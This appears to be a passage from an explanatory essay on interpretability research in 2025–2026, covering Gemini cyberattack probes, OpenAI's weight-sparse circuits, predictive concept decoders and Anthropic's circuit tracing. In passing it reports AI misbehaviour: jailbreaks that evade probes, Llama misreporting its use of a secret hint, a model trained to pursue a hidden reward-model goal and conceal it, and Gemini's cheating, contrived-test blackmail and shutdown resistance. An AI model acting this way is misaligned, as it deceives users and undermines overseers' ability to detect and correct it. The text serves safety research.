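Some readers thought the change was overdue. One had left interpretability off a list of important safety problems in 2021, and said it had dominated for so long partly because the community deferred too much to Olah. But he thanked Nanda for explaining himself, since "most people pivot quietly". David Bau, an academic interpretability researcher, responded to the announcement by defending curiosity, and Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal.

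### Probes for Gemini

The team kept making interpretability tools. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a collection of SAEs and related tools for the whole Gemma 3 family of open models. The release fits the team's view that SAEs are good for discovery, and it lets outside researchers use SAEs without paying to train their own.

The clearest practical result came in January 2026, when Kramár, Engels and colleagues published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They set out to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because such prompts closely resemble legitimate requests from people who defend computer systems. Checking every prompt with a second language model can be very expensive, whereas a probe only reads activations that Gemini has already computed.

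The main problem was length. A simple linear probe gives every token a score and takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose a probe gives a score of 5 to each of the ten tokens in a harmful passage and −1 to every other token, and raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a 20-token prompt, the average is 2 and the probe catches the passage, but in a 1,000-token prompt, the average is −0.94 and the probe misses it.

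Training on long prompts would help, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised the cost of training more than tenfold, so they changed how the probe combines its scores instead. One design uses the highest score, which is 5 for either prompt in the example, but this could make the probe react to a single odd token in a long, harmless text. The design they selected takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. With equal weights, a lone token that scores 5 among tokens that score −1 gives −0.4, while the harmful passage still gives 5.

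The selected probe made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash or the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did when the researchers asked those models to classify the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error measure counted both false alarms and missed attacks, and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. All the test data differed in some way from the training data.

The researchers also combined the two methods, so that the probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe sends 8 per cent of prompts to the language model, the combination makes fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. One combination outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

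Google has since used the researchers' findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini. After Redwood gave up on reverse-engineering, it looked for problems where using a model's internals would beat black-box methods, and found few. In Gemini, probes do about as well as black-box methods and cost far less, which matters when a company has to check every prompt. The probes do not show how Gemini represents a cyberattack, and Nanda's team does not count this kind of work as interpretability in the strict sense.

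The results are also a partial and discouraging answer to Nanda's question about attackers. The new methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the probe, and they did not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks or of harmful requests spread over several messages.

### From activations to training data

By June 2026, the team was also studying which stages of training produce a model's behaviour. Companies first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text. They then usually fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and afterwards use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only the first two stages. The researchers tested how the models handled moral dilemmas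 and harmful requests, how often they cheated on a programming task, and how they answered 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

The two versions behaved very similarly, which surprised the team. The team concluded that SFT is a good stage for making Gemini safer, but warned that this might not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini. One commenter suggested that Google might just be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, which the comparison can't rule out. Another reader pointed out that the comparison also doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of the first stage.

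Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigates why deleting the SFT examples that show bad behaviour is often a poor way to prevent it. It considers seven explanations and studies three of Gemini's traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts used to train Olmo, an open model, and fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to them. Flash still tended to blackmail and to be confused about the date after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but mostly did not after training on the original Olmo answers. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the small share of prompts that mention dates removed the date confusion, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Flash apparently also learned the confusion from the other examples, so developers may have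 to supply better answers instead of just removing bad ones.

Neither study examines the model's internals, so people who specialise in reverse-engineering cannot count the team's recent output as progress on their problem. The researchers did borrow an idea from circuit research when they likened swapping answers between training sets to swapping activations between prompts. This gives some support to the team's claim that interpretability researchers have skills that are useful elsewhere.

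The group has continued its work since then. On 31 July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety researchers published a summary of their recent projects, and Engels has posted about further work on characterising how models behave, including simple AI agents that find differences between models. Arthur Conmy had become less optimistic about interpretability by 2025, and in June 2026 he described his job as post-training to align Gemini better and his mechanistic work as something he did previously. His 2026 papers nevertheless include one with Nanda on steering vectors and another on how language models compute their stated confidence.

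## OpenAI's change of method and its defence of full understanding

While Google DeepMind was moving away from complete reverse-engineering, a small team at OpenAI was looking for a new way to achieve it. In November 2025, the team reported training language models in which almost every weight was zero. The team hoped that a network with few connections would be easier to understand than an ordinary one.

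### Departures and new projects

OpenAI has twice lost many of its interpretability researchers, but this does not mean it decided their research had failed. Olah and colleagues wrote *Zoom In* as OpenAI's Clarity team. Olah left and helped to found Anthropic in 2021, but Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who had worked with him, stayed longer. Both contributed to the project described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023).

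In this project, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. The researchers scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations, much as Cunningham and colleagues scored SAE items. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons, but reported that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 paper from outside OpenAI, tested whether a neuron was active on every text that matched its explanation and on no others, and whether it affected how the model used the concept. The paper found faults in even the highest-confidence explanations.

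GPT-4 may have been bad at explaining neurons, or the neurons may have been too polysemantic to have a short explanation. The researchers found some support for both. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and also when the researchers changed the activation function of the model they were explaining. This suggested that they could make progress by building a different kind of network as well as by improving the explanations.

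By 2024, Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers were training SAEs on GPT-4. Their SAEs keep only the few largest item strengths for each input and set the rest to zero, so researchers can choose the number of active items directly. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, also worked on the project. The team studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and the SAE paper came out the following month.

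That December, *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a blog post for a university course, called the team behind the neuron explanations "departed but not forgotten". But Gao and Dan Mossing, who had both worked on that project, were among the six people who trained the sparse models in 2025. Although OpenAI had lost a lot of experience, the researchers who remained were still trying to reverse-engineer models, so the resignations are poor evidence about whether the research was working.

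### Training with few connections

Olah had wanted to turn a finished network into readable code, and SAEs also start from a finished network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the network instead. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, a neuron can use every number in the vector that the model keeps for a token. Gao and colleagues allowed each neuron to use only a few of these numbers, which they call channels. Spreading a concept over many channels then uses up connections the model needs for other things, so training favours keeping each concept in one place.

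The models are similar to GPT-2 and were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

1. Start with a dense network and adjust all its weights in the usual way.
2. After every adjustment, keep the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.
3. Gradually reduce the share of weights kept during the first half of training, until it reaches the target.
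4. Leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to become permanently inactive.

The researchers do not decide in advance which weights will be zero, so training can replace a less useful connection with a better one. Suppose a matrix of four weights may keep two, currently 0.9 and −0.02. If the next adjustment changes −0.02 to −0.01 and one of the zeros to 0.03, the 0.03 stays and the −0.01 becomes zero.

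Anthropic's researchers had already tried to train models without superposition by limiting how many neurons were active, but the neurons remained polysemantic. Gao and colleagues mainly limited the connections. They also limited activations, but much less strictly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

### How the model closes a string

The simplest circuit OpenAI explained deals with quotation marks. In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one, and the same rule applies to double marks. The model has to keep track of which kind opened the string, and it does this in four steps.

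1. The vector for the opening mark has one channel that indicates a single mark and another that indicates a double mark.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that there is a mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is positive whatever the last token is, so it always attends to the opening mark and copies the type.
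4. A positive copied value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

For example, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of four later tokens. These numbers are invented. The head's attention to each token is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of the query times the key, so the opening mark receives

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+4} \approx 0.97$$

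of the attention. If the type neuron is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head copies 0.97 or −0.97, which is easily enough to tell them apart.

The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. An edge is a nonzero weight, and a node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to a channel. The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found this circuit by following the connections, without first choosing a task to study.

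They also checked part of their explanation on ordinary code. When they fixed the head's query at a constant value, the model's loss rose by only about a sixth as much as when they removed the query. Some but not all of the nodes in the circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data.

### Pruning and ablation

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of some Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. Their search procedure gives every node a switch, and turning a node's switch off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. The procedure adjusts the switches so that the model does the task well with as few nodes on as possible, and the researchers then select a circuit with a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the model gives the right answer a probability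 of about 86 per cent on a typical example.

This procedure tests whether a circuit is sufficient, because nothing outside it carries information about the particular input. The researchers also tested whether the circuit was necessary by removing its nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance fell severely. In the indirect object study, Wang and colleagues had taken their averages over sentences with the same grammar and left every MLP in place, so the model kept a lot of information that OpenAI's test removes.

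The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well, when compared at the same task loss. This is strong evidence that the training made circuits easier to isolate, but weaker evidence that the dense model does the tasks in a more complicated way. A dense model may store a simple mechanism across many neurons, and a search that keeps or removes whole neurons would then find a large circuit.

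Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes, as Wang and colleagues had. The model has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.05, so the model should wrongly close only one.

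The real model did make this mistake on long lists, and its errors followed the activation identified in the explanation as the cause. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors by raising the average. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

The researchers studied only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took roughly a day. The bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, even without counting some components that they left out of the explanation. They thought this circuit would be hard to find without starting from the task. They only partly explained how the model remembers a variable's type.

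None of the circuits fully passes causal scrubbing, a test that uses real activations instead of averages and was much harder to pass in early experiments. Gao and colleagues argue that averages are unlikely to make a wrong circuit look good, but they accept that researchers will need some form of causal scrubbing before they can be fully confident in the circuits.

### The cost, and a route back to dense models

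For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. The researchers could get smaller circuits and a more capable model by enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, since each connection could then go in more places. But they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has more than 100 million weights.

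A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. AI chips are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and zeros scattered through a block save them almost no work. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they do not think sparse models can ever become as efficient as dense ones. They say nobody will be able to build the most capable models this way.

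They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and the dense model's at each layer. A computation could then start in one model and finish in the other, and they trained the combination to match the dense model's predictions. To test this, they changed the channel for quotation mark type in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that predicts colons had a weaker effect.

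This is promising because it shows that a readable part of one model can correspond to something in another. But both experiments used small models and simple tasks, and changing a dense model's answer is easier than fully explaining how it produces that answer. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet". It proposes either extracting sparse circuits from dense models or finding more efficient ways to train models that people can interpret.

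Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to Gao's announcement of the paper by asking how the method could scale to something like the goals and principles a model uses in important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that such circuits would be extremely large, so people might need AI systems to make sense of them. They also say that capable models may do complicated things in ways that have no simple description.

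### What happened in 2026

The most direct challenge came in February 2026, when Drori reproduced OpenAI's main results in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* but argued that the circuits do not reflect what the model computes. One of his two mentors was Jeff Wu, who had helped to lead OpenAI's neuron project in 2023. A search for the smallest circuit that can do a task may find one that works by itself, even though the whole model does the task differently. If performance falls when the circuit is removed, its parts matter, but they may not normally work together as the explanation claims.

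In July, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examined single nonzero weights from the MLP layers without choosing a task. To find when each weight matters, the researchers removed it and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule for those places, such as "the token is a number between 200 and 299", and the researchers tested the rule on new text.

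A good rule has to identify the places where the weight matters without covering places where it does not. Let $L_0$ be the normal loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, $L_f$ the loss when it remains only where the rule applies, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it remains only where the rule does not apply. The score is the smaller of

$$1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\varnothing}-L_0} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_{\varnothing}-L_0}$$

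Suppose removing a weight entirely raises the loss by 0.010. If the loss rises by 0.001 when the weight is kept only where the rule applies, and by 0.009 when it is removed only there, both numbers are 0.9. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75 and rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
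| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Sparse training made a weight about six times more likely to have a reliable rule for when it matters. Most of the surviving weights in OpenAI's model still had no such rule, though the share that did was higher, about a quarter, among the weights that affect the loss most. Knowing when a weight matters is also much less than an explanation of what it does.

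Other researchers, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), limited which neurons could be active instead of which connections could exist. The model in their paper, *Sparse Transformer*, writes children's stories and has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which it uses eight at a time. A language model described each neuron in a sample, then used the description to tell texts that activate the neuron from texts that do not. It was right 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

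Korznikov and colleagues knew which neurons the model was using, so they could also check how well other methods recover them. An SAE with the correct number of items and the correct sparsity found directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 to the true ones. A transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, reached 0.71. Sharkey's team at Conjecture had done a similar check with artificial activations, and its best SAEs recovered nearly every feature. The poorer result comes from a language model, so it is probably a better guide to how SAEs perform in practice. Sparse models may therefore be useful for testing interpretability methods even if they never become large.

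None of these studies trained a large weight-sparse model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used networks with about 416 million weights, of which 25 to 90 per cent were zero. The sparsest had about 42 million nonzero weights, which was within the range that Gao and colleagues had reached. None was close to having only one nonzero weight in 1,000.

Some researchers are instead looking for small circuits in ordinary models, as in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the MLP neurons of ordinary models already give as sparse a description as SAE features. If that holds generally, researchers may be able to find fairly small circuits without training a sparse model.

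### Gao's case for full understanding

In his December 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argued that researchers should still try to understand completely how neural networks work, a goal Google DeepMind's team had given up shortly before. He said in the comments that this was his personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

He argues that understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming. He compares this to finding a fault in a program. A programmer can make the program print a few values as it runs, but each attempt reveals only a little, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program while it is running, which often makes several mistaken assumptions obvious at once.

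The steering experiment could not settle whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 deserved its perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests, but a complete account of how the model makes decisions would have done so. However, Google DeepMind's researchers explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown without looking at its activations, so this kind of question doesn't always require examining a model's internals.

Gao also thinks that deep understanding is more likely to remain useful as AI changes. Developers who know why a safety method works can judge whether it will work on a new kind of system, or at least notice when it is about to fail. Those who have only found that it works are like someone who fixes a program by changing settings at random. He expects many pragmatic methods to break at some point, and thinks the people using them are just hoping the methods will last long enough.

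This is a serious weakness of simple methods, but a detailed account of one small transformer could also become obsolete. Gao hopes that the same patterns recur in many networks. If researchers had a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, they could use what they learned to make an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. The list-closing mistake that sparse and dense models share is a small piece of evidence that patterns recur. Nobody has yet shown that such patterns continue into models thousands of times larger.

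He also argues that researchers can measure their progress. They can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from a written explanation and see how much the model's performance falls, or they can apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. As an example of progress, he compares OpenAI's sparse circuits with the indirect object circuit, in which every attention head has 64 channels. The sparse circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

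Gao concedes that this comparison is not straightforward, because Wang and colleagues studied an existing model while OpenAI built new ones to be easy to interpret. He also says that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest metrics anyone has thought of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He sees this as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve. But a metric on which every method scores zero can't show which methods are getting better, and someone still has to decide which weaker metrics matter.

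Gao points out that AI companies have made rapid progress without a precise definition of AGI. But many of their benchmarks measure work that people want done, whereas a more faithful circuit is not useful in itself. This is why Google DeepMind's team wants to test even ambitious projects on practical tasks. Gao argues that researchers should value rigour more. At present, he says, they have little reason to use a stricter metric, because it takes much more work to produce a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones.

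### Whether full understanding is possible

One commenter asked Gao what full understanding would mean. If it means that a person could answer any question about an AI system, the commenter thought it unattainable, because the system contains far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Allowing plenty of time for each question would not solve this. To be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing else in the network could change it, which again requires knowing the whole network.

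Gao could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this approach, but now thought that self-repair and attention heads that push against the right answer made it difficult in practice. They also doubted that such a modest goal should still be called ambitious, since it sounded much like pragmatic interpretability.

The objection is convincing against the goal of complete human understanding, which Gao himself says might not be possible. But the weaker goal still differs in practice from pragmatic work, because Google DeepMind's team would normally drop research that did not help with a measurable task, while Gao would continue if explanations were becoming more faithful. The commenter didn't want him to stop. They liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many were more likely to apply to future systems. Their main objection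 was to presenting something probably impossible as the goal.

Another commenter gave a different reason to continue. Models may learn to evade the tools used to train them, a problem McGrath's team at Goodfire faces. The commenter thought deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause of bad behaviour instead of training against a signal of it, and might also provide signals that are harder to evade. They believed ambitious projects could succeed within about ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, and suspected that people who wanted to leave the field were less optimistic about that.

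### Steinhardt's alternative

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agrees with Nanda's team that researchers need to test their ideas on real behaviour, and with Gao that networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. But he thinks pragmatic work pays too little attention to that structure, and that the ambitious approach is very indirect and may be impossible. He proposes training an AI system to understand another model, using a task the system could do well only by learning something important about the model's internals. The system would also have to make what it learned accessible to people.

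Gao's critic had excluded a person who answers questions by handing them to another system, but Steinhardt accepts this kind of delegation. He hopes that with enough data and computing power, the assistant will understand the whole model, even though no person does. This makes the goal easier to achieve, but people then have to trust an assistant that is itself a neural network they do not understand.

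Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to limit how much trust the assistant requires. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}a+b)$$

where TopK keeps the 16 largest of 32,768 concept strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder is a language model that receives only $a'$ and a question, and has to answer it. The encoder never sees the question, so it cannot simply pass on an answer. People can inspect the few active concepts to see what the decoder might have based its answer on.

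This encoder is very similar to an SAE, but it learns to pass on whatever helps the decoder predict text rather than to reconstruct activations. Huang and colleagues divided passages into three runs of 16 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, processed the first two runs, and the encoder compressed Llama's activations on the second. The decoder then had to predict the third. Afterwards, the researchers trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about its users, such as whether they were married.

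The decoder sometimes revealed things that Llama did not. In one test, the researchers asked Llama for a large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to claim that it had worked out the answer with a clever mathematical trick. The decoder reported the hint more often than Llama did. In another test, a user got Llama to give dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder recognised the harmful request 50 per cent of the time, while every other method the researchers tried, including asking Llama, did so less than 30 per cent of the time.

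These results are useful because a developer may not be able to rely on a model's own account of what it is doing. But the assistant often did better when the decoder could see all the activations instead of 16 concepts per token. For one complicated jailbreak, removing the limit more than tripled the detection rate. The unrestricted version was also the best at revealing the secret hint. The limit lets people check the assistant's answers, so for now they may have to choose between a more accurate assistant and one they can inspect.

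Inspecting the concepts does not always show whether the decoder is right, either. When Llama refused harmful requests, its stated reason was usually concern for the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts. It also mentioned full stops and references to future events, so this is weak support for the decoder's claim. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test directly why a model refused.

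Steinhardt argues that this approach should improve with more data and computing power, and the decoder got better at most tasks as the researchers trained it for longer. But the concepts stopped becoming much more interpretable after about 100 million tokens of training, and SAEs with 50 active items overtook them. SAEs were also better at identifying a concept that the researchers had added to Llama's activations. Huang and colleagues concluded that an ordinary SAE may still provide the best dictionary for studying what a model represents.

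## Anthropic's continued investment and changing uses

Anthropic faced many of the same obstacles as the other groups but kept a large team on interpretability. Twenty-seven people contributed to its main methods paper of March 2025, while six trained OpenAI's sparse models later that year. Anthropic's contributors included Olah and Hoagy Cunningham, who had helped show in 2023 that sparse autoencoders work on language models.

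Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's progress in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025). After early work on small models, its researchers used SAEs to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them.

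A list of features also does not show how a model uses them. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to activate Austin. Anthropic's next project was to find these chains of features.

### How circuit tracing works

Chains of features are hard to follow through an ordinary model because its MLPs are nonlinear, so one feature's effect on another depends on what else is active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Circuit Tracing* by building a substitute model in which these effects add together.

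1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder uses a few active features to predict what one MLP will output. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the model's vector at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and every later one.
2. Put the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLPs' outputs. This is the replacement model. Its attention heads work as before.
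3. Choose a prompt and correct the replacement model for it. Add back the error in each prediction, and hold the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at the values they had in the original model.
4. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible next tokens. An arrow between two nodes shows how much the first directly adds to the second.
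5. Remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer.
6. Group similar features by hand, then suppress or strengthen them in the original model and check that the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In symbols, if $x^{\ell}$ is the model's vector at layer $\ell$, the features' strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

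The value of an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the strength of $s$ multiplied by the weight between them, $a_s w_{s\to t}$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three features feed a fourth. Their strengths are 2, 3 and 2, and their weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the arrows have values of 3, 3 and 1. If an error node subtracts 1, the fourth feature receives a total of 6. Half of that comes from the first feature, so suppressing it should reduce the total to 3.

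Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented organisation. They gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features for outputting that word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features for outputting "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers guess that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

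The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model, it predicted the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. This test was harder than ordinary text because the researchers used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. After the correction in step 3, the two models' outputs match exactly on the chosen prompt, but only because the researchers have added back everything the features failed to predict. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is right.

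The graphs are also large, even after pruning, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can remain. Anthropic's researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the published examples come from that quarter.

A quarter is a good result for a commercial language model, considering how little of Chinchilla Lieberum and colleagues could explain, but it is very far from the readable replacement for a whole network that Olah's team wanted in 2019. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) gave outside researchers a library for drawing the graphs on popular open models.

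### Where the graphs fail

Holding attention fixed simplifies the arithmetic but hides part of the computation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by induction. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but not the interesting part, which is that the model found "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues admit that older methods explained this.

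Anthropic's researchers had the same trouble when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which of three years the Second World War ended in. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that were active on the correct option, but not to anything that explained how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later extended the method to attention. An attention score comes from multiplying a query by a key, so they could divide it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

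Another failure is more worrying for safety. The researchers gave the model a request for malware, garbled with odd capitals and spelling, and the model refused. The transcoder had been trained on ordinary text and represented the garbled words poorly, so almost all the nodes on those words were errors and the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. Attackers choose unusual text on purpose, so the method may be weakest on the prompts that safety teams most want to understand.

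The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which features for familiar names suppress. To explain why the model makes something up about a person, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about the invented Michael Batkin, a method that works only if the researcher already suspects what is missing.

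Even an active feature may be narrower than its label. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to divide the word among even narrower features. The researchers also mislabelled several addition features at first, although addition is simple enough to check every case. They expected to do worse with dozens of slightly different features for refusal.

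Finally, the replacement model may reach the right answer in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing a feature and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers after it. Drori raised a similar objection to OpenAI's sparse circuits, and Anthropic's researchers had no general answer. They hoped that future transcoders could be trained to match the original model's mechanisms as well as its activations.

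### A model with a hidden goal

Olah's team tested its tools in 2019 by altering an image classifier and asking a colleague to find the alteration. Sam Marks and colleagues did something similar with a language model that had a hidden goal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired that goal.

The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues trained the model to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model also learned to satisfy these biases and hide this from users. The researchers then tested whether investigators could discover the goal, either with black-box access or with access to the model's internals.

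Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several others tried to find out what was wrong with it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. He values the practical experience but says the methods still have to scale.

His account is evidence that the tools can help with an investigation, but only weak evidence that anyone needed to understand the mechanism, because finding a hidden goal is much easier than explaining how the model pursues it. Greenblatt's suspicion that cruder tools would do just as well in such games is therefore unresolved. Settling it would require giving otherwise similar teams different tools and comparing how long they took.

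But the task was better chosen than in many earlier tests, because Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable in cases like this. An investigator who does not suspect a model of flattering its reward model has no reason to train a probe for that behavior, but could get the idea from an unexpected feature, even if nobody knows what circuit the feature belongs to.

### Amodei's target for 2027

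In the same essay, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach a point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He wanted something like a medical scan that would check for deception, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks and other faults. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct any problems and scan it again. He expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic checks and releases its most capable models.

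He was less confident about timing than the target suggests. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so interpretability might come too late. The target is therefore better read as what Anthropic would need to achieve if AI advanced as fast as he feared.

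Amodei wanted other companies to put more resources into interpretability, and warned that Anthropic would try to use it to gain a commercial advantage where customers need explanations for decisions. He also asked governments to control chip exports, since a one- or two-year lead over China might allow time for the research. He did not want governments to mandate scans of models yet, because it was unclear what the law should require companies to do.

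That uncertainty also makes the target difficult to assess. To know whether the tools detect "most model problems", researchers would need a full list of a real model's problems, which nobody has. To know whether the tools do so "reliably", they would need to measure how often the tools miss a problem and how often they raise a false alarm. Deliberately planting faults in a model can help researchers build such a list and measure these errors, but only for the kinds of fault they think to plant.

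### Reading words a model has not written

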